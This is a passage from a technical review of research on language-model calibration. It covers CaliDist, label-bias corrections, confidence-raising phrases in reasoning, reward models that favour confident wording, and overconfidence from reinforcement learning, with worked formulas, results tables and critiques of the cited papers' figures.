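Giving every answer on MSciNLI a confidence of 0.614 would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.228 for CaliDist. This constant confidence would therefore achieve over 90 per cent of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest must come from telling right answers from wrong ones, which CaliDist does to some extent. On the four datasets with published values for Qwen, AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points, for example from 0.638 to 0.683 on MSciNLI and from 0.700 to 0.776 on CommonsenseQA.

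Stronger recalibration methods were tested with Llama on a paraphrase dataset, using the same 200 labelled examples. Isotonic regression reached an ECE of 0.043, and vector scaling, which fits a slope and an offset for each option, reached 0.037. CaliDist's ECE was 0.025 in that comparison but 0.070 in the main results for the same model, dataset and type of hint, so it is unclear which method is better.

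Jawad and Caragea also applied CaliDist to stated confidence, which is often all that a commercial model provides. Average ECE fell for the two open models, from 0.180 to about 0.10 for Llama and from 0.148 to 0.06–0.08 for Qwen. They write that ECE fell for these models in every setting, but their table has exceptions, such as Qwen on the sentence-completion set HellaSwag, where it rose from 0.032 to 0.035. For GPT-4o-mini, average ECE hardly changed, going from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122 depending on the type of hint. When CaliDist was applied to output probabilities instead, the same model's ECE fell from 0.206 to 0.041 or less.

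CaliDist uses a model's sensitivity to a spurious feature, the hint, as a signal of reliability, but does not reduce that sensitivity. Reducing it would mean changing the model, for example along internal directions linked to cue-induced errors. CaliDist can also fail to distinguish a firmly held shortcut from knowledge. If a model labels a sentence pair "contradiction" because it contains "not", and keeps that answer whatever the hints suggest, CaliDist treats the answer as reliable.

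### Corrections for a preferred label

A language model may favour one label, such as "true", whatever the input. Contextual, batch and task calibration estimate this bias and adjust the scores to correct it. Despite their names, these methods aim to improve the model's answers rather than its confidence estimates, so they resemble PopDebias more than temperature scaling.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, compare the three. Contextual calibration gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and treats the resulting probabilities as its built-in preference, which it then corrects for. Batch calibration averages each label's probability over many real inputs and divides by that average:

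$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_j)}.$$

Task calibration is Li and colleagues' own method, for tasks with two texts. It targets models that answer from one text alone, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for natural language inference. On the inference dataset SciTail, over 90 per cent of the wrong answers from Mistral-7B, an open model, matched the answer it gave when it saw only the hypothesis. Let $r_y$ be the probability that the model gives label $y$ when it sees both texts, $s_y$ the probability from the premise alone and $t_y$ the probability from the hypothesis alone. The method picks the label with the highest value of

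$$r_y\,\bigl(2\log r_y - \log s_y - \log t_y\bigr).$$

Suppose a model must choose between "entailment" and "not entailment". It gives "entailment" a probability of 0.7 from the premise alone, 0.9 from the hypothesis alone and 0.6 from both together. Because the probability is lower with both texts than with either alone, task calibration changes the answer to "not entailment", which scores 0.67 against −0.34 for "entailment". Task calibration beat the earlier methods on 9 to 12 of 13 datasets, depending on the model.

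These methods do not necessarily improve calibration in the sense of matching confidence to accuracy. Task calibration scores can be negative, so they are not probabilities, and a researcher would have to convert them into confidence values. Li and colleagues evaluated the methods by accuracy and, for some datasets, F1.

Batch calibration can make a well-calibrated model worse. Suppose 80 per cent of the messages in a batch are spam, and a filter accurately gives half of them a spam probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The filter labels every message spam, is right 80 per cent of the time and has an ECE of zero. Batch calibration divides each message's probabilities by the batch averages, 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for "not spam", and rescales them to sum to one. This turns 0.95 into 0.83 and 0.65 into 0.32, so the filter now labels the second half "not spam" with 68 per cent confidence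 but is right about only 35 per cent of those messages. Overall accuracy falls to 65 per cent and ECE rises to 0.23.

The method treated a true difference in label frequency as model bias. If spam and other messages had been equally common, the same division could have corrected a real bias. Whether confidence improves therefore depends on the true label frequencies, which cannot be determined from a content-free input or an unlabeled batch.

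## Phrases in written reasoning that raise confidence

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer. If certain phrases in those steps raise a model's confidence whether or not the steps are sound, they act like spurious features. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for such phrases in nine open models and then told the models to avoid them. They conclude that this improves calibration "without drops in performance", but their results for individual datasets contradict this conclusion for several of the models.

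### Finding the phrases

Six of the nine models are trained to reason at length, and the other three are ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step. All nine answered 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets: the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the word problems in MathQA, the reading tests RACE and CosmosQA, and the sentence-completion set HellaSwag, which supplies nearly half the questions (10,042).

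Ozaki and colleagues measured a model's confidence by appending "So, the answer is" to its finished reasoning and taking the probability of the option letter it chose. They also asked the models to rate each option from 1 to 10, but the ratings took only a few distinct values.

They then used Lasso regression to predict confidence from the phrases in the reasoning. Let $y_i$ be the confidence after text $i$, and let $x_i$ list how often each phrase occurs in that text, rescaled so that long texts do not count more. The regression picks the weights $\beta$ that minimise

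$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(y_i - x_i^{\top}\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

where $D$ is the number of texts. The penalty on the right sets a phrase's weight to exactly zero unless the phrase improves the prediction enough to pay for itself. A positive weight means that the phrase tends to occur in texts followed by high confidence. Ozaki and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each phrase length and standardised the weights, so that a weight of 2 lies two standard deviations above the average for phrases of that length.

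The weights below are for two small models, R1 Qwen and R1 Llama, that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The regression leaves out common words, so "answer wait let" stands for something like "the answer is B. Wait, let me".

| Phrase | R1 Qwen | R1 Llama |
|---|---|---|
| looking | 2.16 | 1.37 |
| options hmm | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| option | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| answer wait let | 1.54 | 1.31 |
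| total | −1.83 | −0.91 |
| perhaps | −3.89 | −3.28 |
| consider | −5.82 | −1.55 |

"Wait" on its own has a weight of 1.37 in R1 Llama. Ozaki and colleagues note that developers sometimes insert "wait" or "hmm" to make a model reason for longer, and that the same words go with higher confidence. They say the same of "perhaps", but its weight is strongly negative in both models. Only some longer phrases containing it, such as "option perhaps answer" in R1 Qwen, have positive weights.

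The ranking is also somewhat unstable. In an earlier paper in Japanese, *𝑛-gramに基づく推論モデルの信頼度と較正特性の分析* (尾崎, 橋本 and colleagues, 2026), the same group ran the regression on four of the models. The word counts for R1 Qwen match those in the later paper, but the earlier paper's ten highest-ranked words don't include "yes", which the later paper ranks second. This matters because the interventions use only the top five phrases.

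### Why a phrase can go with high confidence

Some phrases mainly indicate the subject of the question. For R1 Qwen, the phrases with negative weights include "pythagorean theorem", "km upstream" and "selling price", which come from mathematics problems. The model was probably less confident on those problems, and avoiding the phrases would not make the problems easier.

Other phrases show that the model has already chosen an answer. Nemotron's highest-ranked phrases include "final answer" and "correct answer". *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, argues that reasoning inflates confidence because the text converges on a conclusion, which makes the matching answer token easy to predict. Length does not explain the effect, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. If a text ends with "so option B corresponds to the passage", a high probability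 for "B" after "So, the answer is" reflects little more than consistency with that sentence. Phrases such as "corresponds option", which has one of R1 Llama's highest weights, would then mark the conclusion without themselves raising confidence.

Even "wait" does not reliably indicate that a model is still undecided. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that "wait" was the most frequent marker of expressed uncertainty in four reasoning models. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about equally often before and after a model settled on its answer. A model can therefore write "wait" while checking an answer it will not change.

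The same phrase can also have weights of opposite sign in different models. "Maybe" has a weight of −4.69 in Phi-4 and 0.52 in GPT-oss, and Ozaki and colleagues conclude that no phrase has a consistent effect. Training, including any reward for confident wording, probably accounts for some of this. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that what "wait" indicates changes with the training recipe and even between checkpoints of the same model.

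### Do the phrases also predict correct answers?

High confidence after a phrase would be justified if the phrase also tended to accompany correct answers. Ozaki and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression that predicts from the same phrases whether an answer is correct. Most of the phrases in their tables have zero weight in this regression, which seems to show that they raise confidence without indicating correctness.

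However, the regression mostly failed. In 49 of the 72 versions (nine models and eight phrase lengths), its AUROC was exactly 0.5, which implies that it gave every answer the same probability of being right. For R1 Llama, its average log loss was about 0.75, whereas predicting the overall accuracy of 61.5 per cent for every answer would have given 0.67. Because the regression did worse than this constant prediction, its results don't show that the phrases carry no information.

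Where the regression worked, single words predicted correctness fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77 in GPT-oss and 0.74 in Qwen 2.5. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied models labelling classroom dialogue, likewise found more words such as "might" and "could" in incorrect reasoning and more words such as "because" in correct reasoning. Some of the phrases may therefore be legitimate signals, and removing those would discard useful information.

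### Suppression and injection

To test whether the phrases cause confidence, Ozaki and colleagues had the models answer again with an extra instruction. For suppression, they told each model that its top five confidence-raising phrases lead to overconfidence and asked it to avoid them. For injection, they asked it to use such phrases, which should make overconfidence worse. Each table cell gives ECE, Brier score, accuracy (%) and AUROC.

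| Model | No extra instruction | Suppression | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 0.713 / 62.7 / 0.502 | 0.318 / 0.700 / 63.0 / 0.510 | 0.312 / 0.704 / 61.6 / 0.542 |
| R1 Llama | 0.245 / 0.615 / 62.0 / 0.691 | 0.079 / 0.769 / 25.1 / 0.528 | 0.267 / 0.723 / 48.8 / 0.728 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 0.896 / 51.0 / 0.517 | 0.334 / 0.859 / 55.3 / 0.637 | 0.409 / 0.898 / 49.6 / 0.544 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 / 0.405 / 79.5 / 0.562 | 0.194 / 0.448 / 73.4 / 0.689 | 0.209 / 0.486 / 71.4 / 0.672 |
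| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329 / 0.944 / 27.4 / 0.587 | 0.205 / 0.657 / 50.1 / 0.777 | 0.245 / 0.849 / 29.7 / 0.600 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.640 / 66.0 / 0.509 | 0.128 / 0.720 / 65.4 / 0.711 | 0.132 / 0.809 / 24.5 / 0.510 |

Suppression lowered ECE in seven of the nine models, left it unchanged in GPT-oss and raised it in Llama 3.3. The Brier score improved in five models and worsened in four. The paper prints the Brier formula for a single probability, but the reported scores appear to be summed over the answer options, which would give a uniform guess over four options a score of 0.75.

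R1 Llama has the largest fall in ECE and the clearest loss of performance. After suppression, its accuracy is about what guessing would achieve, and its average confidence is at most 33 per cent, the sum of its accuracy and ECE. ECE does not penalise a model for guessing if its confidence is correspondingly low. The Brier score does reflect the loss of performance, and is worse after suppression than that of a uniform guess.

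Qwen 2.5 has the opposite problem, because its accuracy before suppression was near chance. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 24.4 per cent on the MMLU questions, while the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4 mini scored 70.5. Under suppression, Qwen's accuracy rose from 31.9 to 72.7 per cent on HellaSwag and from 20.8 to 46.6 on MathQA, but stayed near 25 per cent on the other three datasets. The most likely explanation is that something was wrong with the original answers, such as their format, and the new prompt fixed it on two datasets.

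Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points on four of the five datasets, but a 15-point rise on HellaSwag hid the loss. The model therefore seems to support the claim, because its ECE more than halved while its overall accuracy hardly changed. Almost all of Phi-4's accuracy loss was on CosmosQA, where its score fell from 79.1 to 32.3 per cent under both suppression and injection. Identical scores after opposite instructions suggest a technical failure, which may also explain the higher AUROC, since AUROC rises if the failed answers have low confidence.

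Nemotron's overall figures do not match its results by dataset. Under suppression, accuracy fell by 3 to 21 points on four of the five datasets, but the reported overall accuracy rose from 51.0 to 55.3 per cent. Weighting the five results by number of questions gives a fall from 53.4 to 47.7 per cent. R1 Qwen3 has a similar mismatch. Its reported accuracy under suppression is 82.6 per cent, but the weighted average is 75.9. If the calculations left out unreadable answers, the ECE figures for these two models may compare different sets of questions.

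### Opposite instructions with similar effects

Injection, which should have raised overconfidence, lowered ECE in five of the nine models. In Phi-4 mini, ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.132, but accuracy also dropped to the level of guessing. The table therefore gives the sum of accuracy and ECE, in per cent, as an estimate of average confidence. This estimate is exact if the models are overconfident throughout, as Ozaki and colleagues' calibration curves indicate. Otherwise, it is an upper limit.

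| Model | No extra instruction | Suppression | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 96.1 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| R1 Llama | 86.5 | 33.0 | 75.5 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
| Nemotron | 92.5 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| Phi-4 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| GPT-oss | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 54.2 |
| Phi-4 mini | 94.5 | 78.2 | 37.7 |

In eight of the nine models, the instruction to suppress phrases and the instruction to inject them moved the estimate in the same direction. In the ninth, Qwen 2.5, suppression raised the estimate and injection lowered it, the opposite of the intended effects. We would expect these results if any added instruction disturbed the models' reasoning, regardless of which phrases it named.

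The prompts also changed more than the phrases. The injection prompt included a statement that the model tended to be underconfident and an instruction to use "confident and decisive language". Ozaki and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating suppression in the six reasoning models without mentioning overconfidence. R1 Llama's accuracy still fell sharply, to 28.7 per cent. Nemotron's ECE fell only from 0.415 to 0.404, compared with 0.334 under the original prompt, so most of its apparent improvement depended on the mention of overconfidence. Phi-4 kept its accuracy at 79.4 per cent, but its ECE was 0.201, slightly higher than with no extra instruction.

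The experiments therefore show that a prompt can change a model's confidence, sometimes drastically, but they do not show that the chosen phrases cause the change. The results are easiest to interpret for R1 Qwen and GPT-oss, which gave usable answers throughout and kept their overall accuracy. Suppression lowered R1 Qwen's ECE by 0.016 but did not lower GPT-oss's, and injection lowered R1 Qwen's slightly more than suppression did. Ozaki and colleagues left the comparison with other calibration methods to future work, so it is also unknown whether temperature scaling would have done better.

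Other research also gives reason to doubt that wording controls calibration. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models to be better calibrated and found that they still expressed uncertainty largely as the base model did. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) credits slow, self-correcting reasoning with improving calibration, because it lets a model adjust its confidence as it reasons. However, that study measured stated confidence, not output probabilities.

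### The missing control

A fair test would compare each of the top five phrases with a random phrase of the same length that occurs about as often but has a regression weight near zero. The two phrases should also match in whether they name an option or announce an answer. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of stating a conclusion for the effect of a phrase. Both lists would go into the same prompt, which would not mention overconfidence.

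One random list is not enough, because some words are harder to avoid than others. With 19 random lists and one real one, the real list would produce the largest fall in confidence by chance one time in 20. If the real list lowered average confidence by 3 points and the random lists lowered it by between 1 and 4, the particular phrases would not matter. Injecting the real list should also raise confidence more than injecting the random ones.

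Several other precautions follow from the problems above:

- Choose the phrases on half of the questions and test them on the other half.
- Count how often the banned phrases still appear, since a model may ignore the instruction.
- Score the same questions in every condition, and count unreadable answers as wrong.
- Report accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each dataset.
- Compare the result with temperature scaling fitted on the first half.

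A more direct experiment would edit only the phrases and leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged. The researcher would delete "wait" from a finished text, or replace it with a neutral word, and read the option probabilities again after "So, the answer is". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used similar edits to study trust in explanations. It randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to written reasoning, independently of whether the reasoning contained an error, and checked that the edits did not change features such as length. The same substitutions could test a model's confidence. They would isolate the direct effect of a phrase on the final probability, but would not show its effect on the reasoning the model would have written next.

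## Reward models that prefer confident wording

A model may sound sure because of how it was trained, and telling it to avoid certain phrases doesn't change that training. In the last stage of training, developers usually reward the responses that people, or another model, judge to be better. If those judgements favour confident wording, the model can learn to use it whether or not its answer is right. Confident wording is then a spurious feature of the reward, and removing its influence on the reward should reduce overconfidence.

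### How a reward can teach a model to sound sure

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a rater has chosen the better one. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two rewards, training fits

$$P(\text{rater chooses response 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If raters choose the more assertive of two otherwise equal responses 62 per cent of the time, assertive wording earns about 0.5 extra.

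Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point. A number $\beta$ sets how strongly the starting point holds it back. The ideal result gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the assertive version by $e^5$, or about 148. Suppose the model initially uses assertive wording for 60 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. If training reaches its optimum, those shares rise to 99.6 and 97.4 per cent, and the AUROC of the wording as a sign of correctness falls from 0.70 to 0.51. Real training stops short of this optimum, but even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect.

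Evidence that preference training worsens calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, cites a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues that found the same for RLHF and for DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found no such change in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 600 steps with a leading reward model, stated confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels. However, the model was already instruction-tuned, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of a first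 round of preference training.

Lamparth and colleagues saw overconfidence appear when they tried to remove a different spurious feature, length, by subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Responses became shorter, as intended, but stated confidence rose, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change. They call this reward bias substitution, because suppressing one feature directs the training towards another.

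A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes extra words. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal trained model's average for each feature shifts by that feature's covariance with the reward:

| Reward per unit of length | Reward per unit of confidence | Change in average length | Change in average confidence |
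|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. In the bottom row, the reward doesn't depend on confidence, yet average confidence still rises because shorter responses contain fewer hedges. Inspecting the corrected reward model would not reveal either effect. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then measuring other features such as confidence. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

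### Hedged and direct answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models prefer confident wording. Four are recent and perform well on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on DeBERTa, an older text model. The questions came from MMLU and three other benchmarks, including one on school mathematics.

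In the first test, each answer, right or wrong, appeared in a direct version ("The answer is …") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The reward should be highest for a direct right answer, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and finally a direct wrong answer.

The reward models did not follow this order. On MMLU, the three Skywork models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in only 2 to 6 per cent of cases, AllenAI's model in 28 per cent and DeBERTa in 38 per cent. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points.

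To correct this, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the reward model's activations that represents hedging. They took the final-layer activations at the last token of each response, then subtracted the average for direct versions from the average for hedged ones. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction $p$, known as a probe. They removed it from an activation vector $h$ by computing

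$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the correction removes the entire component along $p$. For example, if $p$ points along the first axis and $h = (3, 4)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is $(1.5, 4)$, and at $\alpha = 1.5$ the correction overshoots to $(-1.5, 4)$. The reward model computes its reward from the changed vector, so it needs no retraining.

The table shows how often the direct version of a right answer scored higher than the hedged version on MMLU, in per cent, before and after full removal. "Recognised" means that the reward model ranked the right answer first when no answer contained a hedge.

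| Reward model | Recognised, before | Not recognised, before | Recognised, after | Not recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5 | 95.4 | 62.7 | 41.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8 | 82.3 | 75.1 | 40.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7 | 98.6 | 65.4 | 33.7 |
| DeBERTa | 64.1 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 39.2 |

Before the correction, the Skywork models almost always favoured direct wording, whether or not they recognised the answer. Afterwards, they favoured it much more often for answers they recognised than for those they did not, with a gap of 20 to 32 points. A large penalty for hedging had apparently masked a weaker signal of the reward model's own uncertainty. The correction was incomplete on school mathematics, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still favoured the direct version for 61 per cent of the answers it had not recognised.

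### Stated confidence levels

In the second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the right answer and recorded which version earned the highest reward. They calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the confidence level in that version and whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first.

Suppose a reward model ranks the right answer first on 60 of 100 questions. It prefers "high" on 48 of those 60 and on 18 of the other 40, and "low" on the rest. The correlation between ranking the right answer first and preferring "high" is 0.36, about the same as for the best uncorrected model. If the reward model preferred "high" at the same rate in both groups, the correlation would be zero.

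For the correction, they found a direction for each confidence level, adjusted the directions to be at right angles to one another, and removed them all. The table gives the correlations with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Reward model | Uncorrected | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 ± 0.007 | 0.328 ± 0.008 | 0.386 ± 0.008 | 0.008 ± 0.006 |
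| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 ± 0.008 | 0.069 ± 0.008 | 0.146 ± 0.008 | 0.000 ± 0.009 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 ± 0.007 | 0.332 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.055 ± 0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.009 | 0.129 ± 0.008 | −0.005 ± 0.009 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 ± 0.008 | 0.008 ± 0.008 | 0.035 ± 0.008 | 0.037 ± 0.009 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.182 to 0.386, the highest value in the table. It also doubled the correlation for the smaller Skywork-Qwen model, but only to 0.146. AllenAI's model improved with half removal but got much worse with full removal. Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the best uncorrected correlation at 0.35, did not improve at any removal strength. Its rise to 0.353 is well within the margin of error, although Fein and colleagues claim in their caption that the increases are significant for every model. DeBERTa's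 correlation stayed close to zero throughout.

Where the correlation was already fairly high, the removed directions probably also carried information about whether the answer was right. Fein and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits the sharp falls for both Llama-based models at full strength. A developer would need labelled questions to choose $\alpha$ for each reward model, because a poor choice can destroy most of the signal.

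Removing the confidence directions did little harm to the reward models' general performance. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by 0.6 points or less for the four recent models and fell from 26.4 to 24.1 per cent for DeBERTa.

### From the reward model to the language model

These correlations describe how a reward model ranks statements of confidence, not the ECE of a language model trained on its rewards. "High" and "low" are not probabilities, so they have no calibration error until someone assigns numbers to them. In the 100-question example, the reward model is right on 73 per cent of the questions where it prefers "high" and on 35 per cent of those where it prefers "low". If "high" meant 95 per cent and "low" meant 70 per cent, confidence would be too high by 22 and 35 points respectively, but the correlation would still be 0.36.

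The second test is also limited because it attaches confidence levels only to right answers. It cannot show whether a wrong answer scores higher with "confidence: high" than with "confidence: low", which is the most important case for overconfidence. The hedging test does include wrong answers, and after the correction their hedged versions scored higher in 47 to 83 per cent of cases on MMLU, depending on the model.

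Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards. A fair comparison would have to rescale those rewards first, because removing the hedging direction can shrink the differences between them. In one Skywork model, it reduced the average difference in reward between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. Without rescaling, training with the same $\beta$ would change the language model much less, and it might end up less overconfident for that reason alone.

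### Replacing neurons with their medians

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons instead of removing a direction. They target five features of a response: its length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they select the neurons whose activations correlate most positively and most negatively with it over 500 examples. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their medians over the same examples.

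The medians are the same for every response, so differences between two responses can no longer affect the reward through these neurons. The method edited 1.7 per cent of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085 per cent in another, FsfairX.

Shinoda and colleagues did not measure confidence or calibration, and confident wording was not one of their five features. Unlike Fein and colleagues, they used the corrected reward models to choose training pairs for two language models. With pairs chosen by GRM, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 47.5 to 50.1 per cent for Llama-3-8B and fell from 57.2 to 56.6 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

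They also tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points in three of four comparisons and fell by 0.3 in the fourth. The score is the share of probability that a model assigns to true answers, so it can rise when a model becomes more confident in correct answers, but it does not compare confidence with accuracy.

The correction seems to have been too weak to reduce FsfairX's bias toward longer responses. The preferred response was longer in 63.2 per cent of training pairs before the correction and 63.4 per cent after it, whereas with GRM the share fell from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent. Llama's win rate with FsfairX still rose from 49.7 to 51.2 per cent, so the improvement can hardly have come from less reliance on length.

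One of their comparisons also shows a small case of substitution. Using a plain length penalty with GRM made Gemma's responses shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks per response from 0.50 to 0.66. With the neuron method, the average was 0.49. A similar count of hedges and confident phrases would have shown whether either correction affected how sure the model sounded.

### Overconfidence without a spurious feature

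Confidence can also rise when the reward does not depend on wording. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers widely use this method for mathematics and code.

Suppose a model faces many questions that it cannot tell apart, and answer A is right for 70 per cent of them. If it chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is

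$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model ends up 100 per cent confident and 70 per cent accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers minimises $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$ instead, and this is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where the model is calibrated.

RLHF can make a model overconfident even when the reward model has no preference for confident wording, so debiasing the reward model would not prevent this kind of overconfidence. Suppose answer A earns an average reward of 0.7, answer B earns 0.3, and the model starts with a calibrated probability of 0.7 on A. Training to the optimum with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ raises that probability to 0.99.

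*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-8B. During GRPO training on mathematics problems, the model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Positive calibration error, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its accuracy must also have risen, by about half as much as its confidence.

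They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response. A product of 0.88 over a 500-token solution would require an average probability of about 0.9997 per token, so the published figures may use some average over tokens instead. If so, the figures partly reflect how predictable the text is, not only how likely the answer is to be right.

### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

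Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration work against each other in an overconfident model. They assume that right responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Shifting probability towards right responses then raises average confidence, whereas better calibration requires lowering it. With $R$ for correctness, $\varphi$ for the confidence attached to a response, $c$ for average confidence and $\ell$ for the calibration loss, the two updates have the inner product

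$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi).$$

Both factors are positive when the model is overconfident, so the product is negative and the updates point in partly opposite directions.

However, this derivation treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration update. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.95 on right responses and 0.85 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 40 points too high. Moving 10 points of probability from wrong to right responses raises accuracy to 0.60 and average confidence to 0.91, so the gap shrinks to 31 points. Such a shift cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. In practice, the damage probably comes from training that also raises the confidence of individual responses, which the derivation leaves out.

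Experiments by Ma and colleagues show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Two earlier methods that add calibration to the reward, RLCR and CCGSPG, had lower ECE than plain GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems but also lower accuracy. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimisation (DCPO), trains accuracy and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence. The reward for correctness updates only the reasoning tokens, and the reward for calibration updates only the confidence tokens.

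DCPO also uses the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question as a target for confidence. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.75. This success rate varies less than the target from a single attempt, which is either 0 or 1. Training combines both targets.

DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128 across five mathematics benchmarks, with about the same accuracy as plain GRPO. Accuracy was 11.8 per cent higher than before training. If that means percentage points, the gain could account for up to 12 points of the 31-point fall in ECE. Some of the fall may also come from measuring confidence differently, since DCPO uses stated confidence, whereas the measurements during GRPO training used token probabilities.

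### Confidence in the final answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues studied a simpler setting, in which a model chooses from a fixed list and its confidence is the probability of the final answer token. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA or OpenAI's content-moderation dataset. They also tested the models on OpenBookQA and XSTest, two related datasets on which they had not trained. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in per cent followed by ECE:

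| Dataset | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Calibration-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 0.168 | 81.3 / 0.060 | 83.8 / 0.148 | 82.4 / 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 0.072 | 91.8 / 0.043 | 94.4 / 0.049 | 95.6 / 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8 / 0.173 | 88.1 / 0.039 | 88.8 / 0.107 | 88.5 / 0.071 |
| XSTest | 83.6 / 0.155 | 86.8 / 0.068 | 86.2 / 0.135 | 88.7 / 0.064 |

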